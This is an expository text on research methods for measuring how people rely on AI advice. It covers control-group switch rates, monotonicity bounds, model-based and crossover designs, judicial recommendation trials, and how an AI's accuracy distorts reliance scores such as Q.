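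These figures don't show how many diagnoses the AI changed, because radiologists might have reported many of the flagged clots anyway. To find out, researchers need the *counterfactual*, the answer the same person would have given on the same case without the advice.

Once a person has seen the advice, researchers cannot observe what that person would have answered without it. A two-stage design uses the person's first answer, given before the advice, as a substitute. Without a first answer, researchers have to estimate the unadvised answer from other people's answers, or from the same person's answers to other cases or on another day.

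### Comparing people with and without the advice

The simplest approach is to randomly assign people either to see the AI's advice or to join a control group that answers without it. Let *c* be the share of the control group's answers that match the advice they would have seen, and *t* the share of the advised group's answers that match the advice they saw. Because assignment is random, *t* − *c* estimates the average effect of showing the advice on how often answers match it.

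Suppose a researcher gives the 100 hotel reviews to two large groups of people who are all like the first person in the running example:

| | Wrong advice (30 reviews) | Correct advice (70 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Control group matches the hidden advice (*c*) | 15 (50%) | 45 (64.3%) |
| Advised group matches the advice (*t*) | 21 (70%) | 60 (85.7%) |
| Average effect (*t* − *c*) | 20 points | 21.4 points |
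| Switch rate, if advice never pushes anyone away | 40% | 60% |
| Switch rate, without that assumption | 40% to 100% | 60% to 100% |

The average effects are almost equal, which makes it look as if people followed good and bad advice equally readily. But advice can only win over people who would otherwise have given a different answer, and there were fewer of them when the AI was right (35.7% of answers) than when it was wrong (50%). Dividing by the share who could still be won over gives the switch rate:

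switch rate = (*t* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

For wrong advice this is 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 40%, which is the first person's 1 − RSR. For correct advice it is 0.214 ÷ 0.357 = 60%, which is the same person's RAIR. Neither calculation requires asking anyone for a first answer.

Economists use the same formula to study political messages and advertising. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the share of people who act after receiving a message, among those who would not have acted without it. In one of their examples, the message is Fox News and the action is voting Republican. The rate leaves out viewers who would have voted Republican anyway, just as RAIR and RSR leave out confirmation cases.

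The share of the advised group's matches with wrong advice that happened because of the advice is (*t* − *c*) ÷ *t*, or 6 of 21 (29%). Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity and point out that it matters in court. Courts have often held an exposure legally responsible for a harm if it more than doubled the risk, because it is then more likely than not to have caused the harm in a given case. Here, wrong advice makes people only 1.4 times as likely to make the AI's mistake, so on these figures the advice probably wasn't the cause in a given case.

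The hospital manager who wants to know what would happen if the AI were withdrawn needs only *t* and *c*. The differences between them show that withdrawing the AI would prevent 6 mistakes and bring back 15. This holds whatever individual staff were thinking, as long as the control group worked under the same conditions.

Existing experiments often contain the necessary data. In Chen and colleagues' tutoring experiment, seeing the AI's wrong label raised the share of answers that matched it from 52% to 66% among tutors and from 54% to 76% among people recruited online. If the cases with and without advice were comparable, the wrong label changed about 29% of the tutors' answers that would otherwise have differed from it, and 48% of such answers in the online group. The two groups' overreliance rates, 66% and 76%, differ by only 10 points.

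When there are more than two options, researchers have to record which wrong answer the control group chose. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, 51% of unaided answers were also wrong, and 64% of answers given with its suggestion and an explanation matched its mistake. The switch rate would be 27% if every unaided mistake had been the AI's ingredient and 64% if none had been.

Using a control group also gives a less precise estimate than collecting first answers, for the same number of answers. With 30 wrong-advice answers in each group, treated as independent, the estimated switch rate of 40% has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. A two-stage design with 30 wrong-advice cases has a standard error of about 13 points, and a control-group study would need 75 answers in each group to match that.

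The shortage is worst for individuals. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), each doctor diagnosed 12 images, three of them without AI assistance. The AI was wrong on a third of the images, so on average each doctor judged only one image unaided that the AI would have gotten wrong. Such data can support an estimate for doctors as a group, but not for an individual doctor.

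### When advice pushes people away

The switch-rate formula works only if seeing the advice never moves anyone away from the AI's answer. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. For example, someone who would have called a review fake must still call it fake after learning that the AI agrees. The running example meets this assumption by design, since the first person never drops an answer that the AI confirms.

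People sometimes move away from the answer they are advised to give. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, give distrust, annoyance and a feeling of being coerced as reasons why a message might backfire. An AI's explanation can also be so unconvincing that it makes a person reconsider an answer they shared with the AI, which is good if that answer was wrong.

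A control group can't reveal how many people the advice moved in each direction. Suppose 30 people judge a fake review after seeing an AI's wrong answer. Without the advice, 15 would have been right and 15 would have made the same mistake as the AI. If all 15 in the first group switch to the AI's answer and 9 in the second group reject it because of the advice, 15 + 6 = 21 people give the wrong answer. The total would also be 21 if 6 people in the first group switched and nobody in the second group did.

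Without monotonicity, the data therefore give only a range:

larger of 0 and *t* − *c* ≤ share of cases switched to the AI's answer ≤ smaller of *t* and 1 − *c*

When the advice was wrong, people switched towards the AI in at least 20% and at most 50% of all cases. That is 40% to 100% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. Tian and Pearl show that *t* and *c* alone can't narrow the range further.

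The formula therefore gives a minimum. This is still useful if we are worried that people follow wrong advice, because at least 40% of those who would have been right followed it. It is much less useful for judging whether people can tell good advice from bad. The switch rate could be as low as 60% for correct advice and as high as 100% for wrong advice, so we can't be sure that people followed good advice more readily.

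The top of the range is usually implausible, and a weaker assumption can rule it out. If a two-stage pilot suggests that people drop no more than 5% of the answers the AI confirms, the switch rate for wrong advice must be between 40% and 45%. The pilot has to use similar people and cases, and asking for a first answer may change how often people drop confirmed answers.

Some apparent backlash is also just inconsistency. A person who guesses by tossing a coin will sometimes give a different answer with the advice than they would have given without it, even if they ignore the advice. Changes toward the advice and changes away from it cancel out in *t* − *c*, so the formula correctly gives an effect of zero.

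### When people don't look at the advice

Some people in the advised group may not read the advice. If the AI's answer appears only after a click, for example, *t* includes people who never clicked. Suppose a random half of the advised group clicks. For the wrong advice in the running example, *t* would fall from 70% to 60% and the estimated switch rate from 40% to 20%, although people who read the advice would be just as easily swayed as before.

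Dividing by the share who looked fixes this only if the people who look are typical. They probably aren't, since people are more likely to consult an AI when they are unsure. Jun and Lee found that a correction of this kind that is popular in economics doesn't generally estimate the persuasion rate of any group of people, and that a common approximation to it can exceed 100%. They recommend treating (*t* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*) as a lower limit on what the message would do if everyone received it. Researchers who log which people opened the advice can instead estimate the switch rate for those who open it when it is available.

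The lower figure may be more relevant to anyone deciding whether to install the software, because staff will ignore some of its advice too.

### Estimating the missing answer with a model

A control group gives an average across many people. Tejeda and colleagues wanted to know how each person's reliance varied from case to case, so they used a statistical model to estimate what that person would have answered without advice. The model bases each estimate on how well the person did on other pictures and how well other people did on the picture in question.

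The 60 participants in their one-stage experiment each classified 192 noisy pictures with the AI's help and 64 without. The order was random, so each picture was an unaided case for some people and an advised case for others. The unaided answers provide estimates of each person's ability, *a*, and each picture's difficulty, *d*. If θ is the probability that a person would classify a picture correctly alone, then:

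log(θ ÷ (1 − θ)) = *s* × *a* − *d*

The remaining term, *s*, describes how sharply a picture separates able participants from less able ones. If *s* and *a* are both 1, a participant has a 73% chance of being right on a picture of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.

The next step is to work out how likely the person's own answer is to match the AI's. If the AI is right, this probability is θ. If the AI is wrong, the person has to make the same mistake. The model assumes that people who are wrong are equally likely to choose any of the 15 wrong categories, so the probability is (1 − θ) ÷ 15. Call either probability *c*. A person whose own answer matches the advice keeps it, and a person whose answer differs switches with probability α:

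probability that the final answer matches the advice = *c* + (1 − *c*) × α

If we write *t* for the left-hand side and solve for α, we get (*t* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*). The model has the same form as the control-group estimate and relies on the same monotonicity assumption, but *c* is now specific to a person and a picture.

In the model, α depends on the person's confidence (low, medium or high), the AI's confidence (in four bands), and which of three classifiers gave the advice. The person's confidence in an unaided answer is also missing whenever they saw advice, so the model estimates it by assuming that people tend to be more confident on pictures they are more likely to get right.

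One classifier was less accurate than people on average, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. The model's estimates suggest that participants switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when their classifier was more accurate. They received feedback after every picture, so they could learn how accurate their classifier was.

To check these estimates, Tejeda and colleagues ran a two-stage experiment with 75 other people, whose switching they could observe directly. The pattern was similar, though some of the numbers differed. This is good evidence that the model detects real differences in reliance, but it can't validate the exact values, because if answering first makes people cling to their answers, accurate estimates from the one-stage experiment should differ from the two-stage results.

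Final accuracy was also similar, at 57%, 62% and 68% for the three classifiers in the one-stage experiment and 56%, 61% and 65% in the two-stage one. Tejeda and colleagues conclude that the choice of design makes no important difference to how people rely on the AI. Similar accuracy is weak evidence for that, because people can be equally accurate but rely on the AI differently, like the two in the running example.

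They also tested the model on data they had not used to fit it. It reproduced the main trends but somewhat underpredicted how much the AI's help improved accuracy. One possible reason is that participants saw all 16 categories shaded by how probable the AI considered them. Someone torn between a dog and a cat could use the shading to decide, even if the AI's top choice was a bear. In the model, however, people can only keep their own answer or take the AI's top choice.

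Another possible reason is that α doesn't depend on whether the advice is right, so two disagreements with the same confidence levels have the same chance of a switch. If someone recognises a mistake by looking at the picture again, but neither confidence level reflects this, the model can't represent it. The model could reproduce the first person's switch rates of 60% and 40% only if the difference came entirely from confidence. This is a serious limitation for studying whether people can tell good advice from bad.

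The assumption about wrong answers can also mislead. Suppose that people are right about a blurred picture half the time, and that the AI calls it a cat when it is really a dog. Under the model, about 3% of people would call it a cat unaided. If 40% do so after seeing the advice, the estimated switch rate is 38%. But cats and dogs look alike. If 20% of people would have said "cat" anyway, the true switch rate is only 25%. A control group avoids this error because the researcher counts how many people make the AI's mistake without advice.

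Tejeda and colleagues' estimates are also probably less certain than they look, because they fitted the switching probabilities as if they had observed each missing answer and confidence rating, when they had only the model's most likely value for each.

Later researchers have loosened some of these assumptions. Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024), in *Mix and Match*, model the population as a mixture of several types of decision maker, and predict people's decisions better than the methods they compare it with. The types matter because an average switch rate of 50% could mean that everyone switches half the time, or that half the people always follow the AI and half never do. Li and colleagues drop the assumption that people always form their own answer first and then decide whether to replace it. In their model, advice can change how people weigh the features of a case.

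In July 2026, Marques Mourato and Boidot argued in *Probabilistic modeling of JAS behavior* that the table of switching probabilities in Tejeda and colleagues' model needs refining to explain some unexpected results. They tested their own models on the original picture data and on data from sonar analysts who looked for naval mines with advice from two humans and an AI.

However, predicting people's final answers more accurately doesn't guarantee a better estimate of what they would have answered without advice. Two models can predict the same final answers but give different estimates of how many of them people would have given anyway. The best check is still to compare these estimates with unaided answers to the same cases.

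### Reading the same cases twice

A crossover study obtains the unaided answer from the same person on a different day. Each participant judges the same cases with and without the AI, with a gap in between (a washout period) to give them time to forget the cases. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists assessed 658 cases both ways, four weeks apart. Each pathologist served as their own control, which gave 5,264 pairs of assessments. Eight people would have been too few to split into two comparable groups.

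A crossover study also avoids the anchoring that a two-stage design might cause, because participants don't have to commit to an answer just before seeing the advice.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest study of this kind among radiologists. In it, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without predictions from CheXpert, an AI from 2019. The radiologists gave the probability that each condition was present. The reference answer was the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

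Agarwal and colleagues used three designs because each has a different weakness:

- Radiologists read 60 patients' X-rays, 15 in each of the four information conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. They had nothing to remember, but no patient provided both an aided and an unaided reading by the same radiologist.
- Radiologists read 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. This gives matched readings but depends on the radiologists forgetting.
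- Radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it. They couldn't remember a prediction they hadn't yet seen, but a change might come from looking at the X-ray a second time.

The two-week gap seems to have kept AI predictions seen in one session from influencing estimates in a later one. Radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. Agarwal and colleagues also found no sign that the order of the conditions affected diagnostic quality, though radiologists became faster with practice.

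The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions still influenced their diagnoses, which improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

With paired readings, Agarwal and colleagues could also investigate why. They describe how radiologists combine two sources of evidence with a simplified rule:

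log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × strength of the AI's evidence + *d* × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

Strength here is also on a log scale. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own (*b* was smaller than *d*). They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

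Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of a condition at 2 to 1, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If the prediction is independent of the radiologist's estimate, the odds should rise to 8 to 1. But if the prediction is based on the same shadow the radiologist already noticed, it adds little, and the odds should stay close to 2 to 1. A radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight in general and still be too reassured when it agrees with them. RAIR and RSR would miss this second error, which arises in confirmation cases.

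Paired readings are less reliable for deciding whether the advice changed a particular answer, because doctors don't always interpret the same scan the same way twice. If the first person in the running example ignored the AI but changed 10% of their answers from one day to the next, they would seem to have switched to the AI's answer in about 4 of the 40 disagreements and dropped about 6 of the 60 answers the AI had agreed with. Comparing *t* with *c* over many cases reduces the problem, as does having some participants read the cases twice without the AI.

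Researchers also have to choose the order of the readings. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists always read the scans without the AI first and then with it in the same week, because the researchers feared the radiologists might otherwise remember the AI's predictions. This order prevents the AI from influencing the unaided reading, but any improvement could also come from practice or from seeing the scan again. Randomising the order balances practice between the two conditions but makes it more important that the washout period between readings works.

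Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, combined a crossover with a two-stage design. Fifty-one high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI's advice and once without, 28 days apart and in random order. In the AI session, they gave a first answer before seeing each prediction. Comparing the same student's two unaided answers to the same X-ray can show whether the AI session's procedure itself affected performance.

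There was no sign that the first session carried over into the second (p = 0.55), although a study of this size could miss a modest effect. The drawback of the long gap was that 17 of the 68 students who enrolled didn't complete both sessions.

The study also shows that splitting any of these estimates into right and wrong advice is difficult when the correct answer is in doubt. According to the labels in the public dataset the X-rays came from, the AI was right on 70% of them, and its advice raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% (p = 0.002). Three radiologists then graded the X-rays independently and considered 23 of the 50 too doubtful to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance (p = 0.18).

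The AI had learned from the same dataset's labels, so it probably shared some of their errors. A student who followed such an error would get credit for accepting good advice. The radiologists' grades are also imperfect, because the radiologists often disagreed before discussing the cases, and 27 X-rays provide less evidence than 50. The average effect on agreement, *t* − *c* over all cases, can be calculated without a reference answer, which is needed only to divide reliance into good and bad.

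### Randomising what a judge sees

Experiments on real decisions raise a further difficulty, because the decision can determine whether anyone learns the right answer. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment in which a judge decided whether to release people who had been arrested. In randomly selected cases, the judge received risk scores and a recommendation from an algorithm.

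Here *c* is how often the judge's decision matches the recommendation when the recommendation is hidden, and *t* is how often it matches when the judge can see the recommendation. Both are easy to count. But if the judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court if released, so that case has no reference answer. Comparing the people released with and without recommendations would be misleading, because the recommendations may have changed who was released.

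The 2020 paper deals with this through principal stratification, grouping people by what would happen to them under each possible decision. The recommendation can't move anyone between groups, so comparisons within a group are fair. But researchers can't observe which group a person belongs to, so they need extra assumptions to estimate the effects for each group.

Randomisation solves part of the problem by itself. Take a made-up trial in which the algorithm recommends detaining 200 people in each of two randomly formed groups:

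| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 100 | 128 |
| Released and missed court | 40 | 24 |
| Released and came to court | 60 | 48 |

Apart from chance, both groups contain the same number of people who would miss court if released. The judge released 40 of them without seeing the recommendation and 24 after seeing it. If the recommendation to detain never led to a release, it switched the judge's decision from release to detention in 16 of those 40 cases, a switch rate of 40% for correct advice. For people who would have come to court, the recommendation was wrong, and the judge switched in 12 of 60 cases, or 20%.

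The switch rate leaves out the 100 people who would have been detained anyway because they are confirmation cases, so we don't need to know what they would have done.

This doesn't work for recommendations to release someone. The disagreements then involve people whom the judge would have detained without the recommendation, and nobody knows how many of them would have come to court if released. We could count how many more people were released and came to court, but we couldn't tell what share of the judge's unnecessary detentions that increase represents.

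*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) gives a more general framework for comparing a human alone, an AI alone and a human with an AI when researchers randomise which cases come with a recommendation. Applying the framework to an experiment with a pretrial risk assessment showed no improvement in the accuracy of a judge's decisions to impose cash bail.

These methods require that the recommendation affect what happens to people only through the judge's decision. They also require that a recommendation shown in one case not influence decisions in other cases, which is harder to guarantee when the same judge decides them all. A judge who keeps seeing the algorithm's recommendations may learn what kind of defendant it rates as risky and start detaining similar people when the recommendation is hidden. Decisions made with and without the recommendation would then become more alike,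 and the trial would understate the algorithm's influence.

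## How does the AI's accuracy affect the measured rates?

The calculations so far have used one AI with a fixed accuracy. If a hospital replaced its AI with a more accurate one, its reliance scores would probably change. The new AI would give wrong advice less often, which would change some scores even if nobody behaved differently. Staff who knew the new AI was more accurate might also follow it more readily.

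### The same behaviour with a better AI

Suppose the first person in the running example gets a new AI that is right in 90 of 100 cases instead of 70. They still agree with 86% of correct advice and 70% of wrong advice.

| Out of 100 decisions | AI 70% accurate | AI 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice | 60 | 77 |
| Rejects correct advice | 10 | 13 |
| Follows wrong advice | 21 | 7 |
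| Rejects wrong advice | 9 | 3 |
| Agreement rate | 81% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 69% | 80% |

A person who follows 70% of wrong advice will follow it 21 times in 100 decisions if the AI is 70% accurate, and 7 times if the AI is 90% accurate. Overreliance as a share of all decisions therefore falls from 21% to 7%, although the person is no better at resisting wrong advice. As a share of the cases with wrong advice, it stays at 70%.

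The agreement rate rises by only 3 points because this person agrees with wrong advice almost as often as with correct advice. Someone who agreed equally often with both would have the same agreement rate however accurate the AI was.

The AI's accuracy also determines which person gets more answers right. With the original AI, the first person and the stubborn person both get 69 right. If their overreliance and underreliance rates stay the same, the first person would get 80 right with the 90% accurate AI and the stubborn person 74. With an AI that is right half the time, the first person would get 58 and the stubborn person 64.

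The AI's accuracy can affect how much an experiment appears to improve reliance. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right on 75% of trials. "Appropriate reliance", which in that paper means accuracy, was 61.7% in the first condition and 66.9% in the fourth. But people in the fourth condition followed more of the wrong advice (64% instead of 56%) as well as more of the correct advice (77% instead of 68%). The paper concludes that the conditions differed in how often people followed the AI, not in how well they recognised its mistakes. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had followed it at the same rates, the improvement would have been less than 1 percentage point instead of 5.

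Counts of rejected advice can mislead in the same way. People in the first condition rejected 32% of the correct advice and 44% of the wrong advice. But because there was three times as much correct advice, they rejected correct advice on 24% of all trials and wrong advice on only 11%, which makes it look as if they were more likely to reject advice when it was correct.

The switch rate isn't immune either. Suppose the first person still disagrees with the new AI in 40 cases, but the AI is now right in 35 of those instead of 25. If RAIR and RSR both stay at 0.60, the person switches in 21 + 2 = 23 of the 40, and their switch rate rises from 52.5% to 57.5%. They finish with 79 correct answers, 11 fewer than the AI, when previously they were only one behind. (The table gives 80 because it holds the overreliance and underreliance rates fixed instead of RAIR and RSR.)

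A comparison between two ways of using an AI can also depend on the AI's accuracy. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used data from ten sets of decisions to compare ordinary AI advice with having a second person settle each disagreement between the first person and the AI. Using a second person gave more accurate results in all ten. It was about 10 percentage points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. If those two differences stayed the same, the advantage would disappear with an AI that was right about 53% of the time.

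### Which accuracies are possible?

Schoeffer and colleagues separate how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. Their framework is for tasks with two options and an AI that does better than chance. It needs only the AI's accuracy (*p*), the agreement rate (*A*) and the accuracy of the final answers, not first answers.

We have already seen that the first person's 81% agreement rate could have gone with anything from 51 to 89 correct answers. Schoeffer and colleagues work out this range for any AI accuracy and agreement rate. Their formulas come in three cases, but we can write them more compactly:

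lowest accuracy = |*p* + *A* − 1|

highest accuracy = 1 − |*p* − *A*|

They also calculate the expected accuracy of someone who has no *discernment*, meaning that they are equally likely to follow the advice whether it is right or wrong:

accuracy without discernment = *pA* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*)

For an agreement rate of 81% and an AI accuracy of 70%, this is 56.7% + 5.7% = 62.4%. The first person's 69% is better than that, but well below the 89% they could have reached with the same agreement rate.

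The framework's score for the quality of reliance, *Q*, is the person's position within the possible range:

*Q* = (accuracy − lowest accuracy) ÷ (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy)

For the first person, *Q* is (69 − 51) ÷ (89 − 51) = 0.47.

The range of possible final accuracy narrows as the AI gets more accurate. With the 90% accurate AI and an agreement rate of 84%, final accuracy must be between 74% and 94%. How well people choose when to agree with the AI therefore affects final accuracy less when the AI is very accurate.

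A more accurate AI is also harder to beat. People can beat it only if their agreement rate is above 2*p* − 1, which is 40% for an AI that is 70% accurate and 80% for one that is 90% accurate. With a weaker AI and few cases, they may beat it by luck. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, someone who follows a random 7 of 10 recommendations from a 70% accurate AI has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI.

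### Is the right amount of agreement equal to the AI's accuracy?

A person can be perfectly accurate only if their agreement rate, *A*, equals the AI's accuracy, *p*, since someone who never makes a mistake agrees with the AI exactly as often as it is right. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore call an agreement rate above the AI's accuracy over-reliance and one below it under-reliance. "Over-reliance" already has several meanings, and this adds another. By this definition, the first person over-relies on the 70% accurate AI, agreeing with it 81% of the time, but under-relies on the 90% accurate one, agreeing with it only 84% of the time.

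The AI's accuracy is a poor target for how often people should follow its advice if they are far from perfect at telling correct advice from incorrect. Schoeffer and colleagues apply their framework to a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the AI was right 67.4% of the time. One group followed its advice 85.9% of the time and got 61.5% of answers right. Schoeffer and colleagues say that this group over-relied on the AI, since the optimal level of agreement was 67.4%. But they observe that the participants behaved much like people choosing at random when to follow the AI, and someone who chose at random and followed it 67.4% of the time would be right only 56% of the time. Following the AI every time would have raised the participants' accuracy to 67.4%.

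*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

### Can *Q* compare different AI systems?

Schoeffer and colleagues write that *Q* is independent of the AI's accuracy, which would allow researchers to compare studies that used different AI systems. *Q* always runs from 0 to 1, but its formula contains *p*, and the score for someone with no discernment depends on *p*.

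We can work out that score when the agreement rate is at least as high as the AI's accuracy. The distance from the lowest possible accuracy is then:

*pA* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) − (*p* + *A* − 1) = 2(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*)

The whole range has a width of 2(1 − *A*). Dividing the first by the second gives:

*Q* without discernment = 1 − *p*

Someone who rejects a few pieces of advice at random will therefore score, on average, 0.30 with an AI that is 70% accurate and 0.10 with one that is 90% accurate. The first score is higher because the less accurate AI makes more mistakes for them to reject by chance, not because they are better at spotting mistakes.

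When agreement is at least as high as the AI's accuracy, *Q* equals the share of rejected recommendations that are wrong. The first person rejects 19 recommendations, 9 of which are wrong, so *Q* is 9 ÷ 19, or 0.47.

At lower agreement rates, *Q* measures something else:

| Agreement rate (for an AI that is right more than half the time) | What *Q* equals | *Q* without discernment |
|---|---|---|
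| At least *p* | Share of rejected advice that was wrong | 1 − *p* |
| Between 1 − *p* and *p* | Share of wrong advice that the person rejected | 1 − *A* |
| At most 1 − *p* | Share of followed advice that was correct | *p* |

So *Q* isn't a consistent measure of discernment even for a single AI. With the 70% accurate AI, someone who follows a random 20% of the advice scores 0.70, while someone who follows a random 90% scores 0.30.

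The first person's score also changes when they get the better AI. Their agreement rate of 84% is now below the AI's accuracy, so *Q* becomes the share of wrong advice they reject. Their *Q* therefore falls from 0.47 to 0.30, even though they respond to correct and wrong advice exactly as before.

Schoeffer and colleagues use *Q* to compare Liu and colleagues' experiment with one of their own from 2024, in which the AI was right 57.1% of the time. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the figures they report.

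| Experiment and type of explanation | Agreement rate | *Q* | *Q* without discernment | Agreement with correct advice minus agreement with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, static | 86% | 0.29 | 0.33 | −2 points |
| 2021, interactive | 88% | 0.22 | 0.33 | −6 points |
| 2024, none | 60% | 0.53 | 0.43 | 17 points |
| 2024, task-relevant features | 61% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 11 points |
| 2024, gendered features | 57% | 0.52 | 0.44 | 14 points |

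Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that the quality of reliance was lower in the 2021 experiment, and suggest that the task or the participants' backgrounds might explain why. Their conclusion holds up, since people in the 2021 experiment did no better than chance and people in the 2024 experiment did somewhat better. But about 0.10 of the gap in *Q* comes from the difference in the AIs' accuracy. (Schoeffer and colleagues do acknowledge that their charts are limited in comparing studies whose AIs differ in accuracy.)

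The difference in the last column is a better basis for comparison. It is zero for anyone without discernment, regardless of how accurate the AI is or how often they follow it. For the first person, it is 16 points with either AI.

Like any score based on final answers, it also reflects what people already knew. The first person's own answers give a difference of 14 points before they see any advice. Researchers who have recorded first answers can use RAIR + RSR − 1 instead.

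### When people know how accurate the AI is

These calculations assume that people treat an AI's advice the same way however accurate the AI is. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested this assumption. Participants read about 40 speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own.

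In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, Yin and colleagues told some participants that the AI had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and told others nothing about its accuracy. These claims were true, because the researchers had built four AI systems with those accuracies. But they chose 40 dates on which all four made the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from what people believed about the AI.

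People who heard that the AI was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who heard a lower figure or none. The figure they heard explained about 6% of the variation in switch rates and 4% in agreement rates. The effect on agreement rates is probably smaller because they include confirmation cases.

After 20 dates, participants saw how many predictions they and the AI had got right. The AI's accuracy was 80% for everyone. In the second half, the accuracy people had originally been told explained only 1.4% of the variation in switch rates. People generally followed the AI more than before, even if they had expected it to be 90% or 95% accurate. Yin and colleagues suggest that people were comparing the AI with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the AI.

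A second experiment, with 757 people, used an AI that was right either 55% or 100% of the time in the first half. People who saw it get everything right still followed it more if they had first been told it was 90% accurate rather than 60%. Among people who saw it get only 55% right, the stated accuracy no longer made a detectable difference. Yin and colleagues couldn't compare the 55% and 100% groups because they had judged different dates.

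A third experiment, with 1,042 people, solved this problem. Everyone judged the same dates, and the AI was right on 55%, 80% or 100% of them in the first half. In the second half, the AI gave everyone identical advice, but people who had seen it do better in the first half switched to its answer more often. This was true whether they had been told at the start that it was 50% or 90% accurate.

Yin and colleagues report overall agreement and switching without separating correct advice from wrong advice. Participants learned only the AI's total score, not which predictions were wrong. Knowing the score could make them more willing to follow the AI in general, but it would be unlikely to help them recognise a particular mistake.

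Suppose the first person in the running example learns that their new AI is 90% accurate and now follows 84 of its 90 correct recommendations and 8 of its 10 wrong ones. Their overreliance rate rises from 70% to 80%, but the number of answers that follow wrong advice falls from 21 to 8, and their accuracy rises from 69% to 86%. Researchers could report that the better AI increased overreliance if they divide the answers that follow wrong advice by the number of wrong recommendations, or that it reduced overreliance if they divide by the total number of answers.

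### What happens when nobody mentions the accuracy?

A later experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), tested what people do if they don't know that an AI is bad. Participants read five transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw GPT-4's guesses and could switch to them.

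GPT-4 was right on 56% of the full set of transcripts. The researchers selected groups of five transcripts on which it was right once, twice or three times, so its accuracy was 20%, 40% or 60%. They told half of the participants the AI's accuracy on their five transcripts.

| Accuracy of the AI | Participants' own accuracy | Switched, accuracy not disclosed | Switched, accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
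| 20% | 28% | 22% of transcripts | 14% of transcripts |
| 40% | 41% | 24% of transcripts | 17% of transcripts |
| 60% | 37% | 25% of transcripts | 23% of transcripts |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy relied on all three AIs about equally. On average, they expected the AI to be right on three of the five transcripts, which was true only of the most accurate one. Disclosing the accuracy significantly reduced switching to the two less accurate AIs but made no significant difference for the most accurate one. People who used the 20% accurate AI without knowing its accuracy ended up less accurate than they had been on their own, and disclosure prevented this drop.

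The comparison between the last two columns is reliable because the people in each row saw the same transcripts and the same advice. Comparisons between rows are weaker because the transcripts paired with the worst AI were also harder. Participants were right on only 28% of them, below the 33% they would have got by guessing.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust their reliance too much in response to the AI's accuracy. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, Dunning and colleagues found in 2024 that people tend to over-rely on highly accurate AI agents and under-rely on less accurate ones. Raees and Papangelis warn that someone who accepts everything an accurate system recommends may perform well but is merely complying with it.

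### Comparing two AI systems

A fair comparison depends on the question. If a hospital is choosing between two AIs to buy, its staff should use each one on the same representative cases, with the information about its accuracy that they would have in practice. The accuracy of the staff's final decisions will then reflect differences in both the advice and how people respond to it, which both matter to the hospital.

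To find out why one AI leads to better decisions than another, researchers have to separate the effect of its advice from the effect of people's prior impressions of it. Yin and colleagues did this by giving everyone identical advice and varying only what people had heard about the AI or seen it do before.

Either way, readers need to know how accurate each AI was on the cases in the study, which may differ greatly from its usual accuracy. It did in the hotel-review experiment, where half of the AI's advice was wrong. If the researchers had told participants the AI's usual accuracy, participants might have followed more of its advice, including the wrong advice.

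Readers also need to know what participants were told and whether they got feedback. With separate rates for correct and wrong advice, readers can recalculate agreement and accuracy as if both AIs had been equally accurate. The recalculation removes only the arithmetic effect of the difference in accuracy, since people might have behaved differently if the AI had been more or less accurate.

A more accurate AI also provides less evidence about overreliance, because it gives wrong advice in fewer cases. An overreliance rate of 70% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points if it comes from 30 independent cases with wrong advice, but about 14 points if it comes from 10. Researchers can select extra cases that the AI gets wrong, but participants who receive feedback will then underestimate its normal accuracy.

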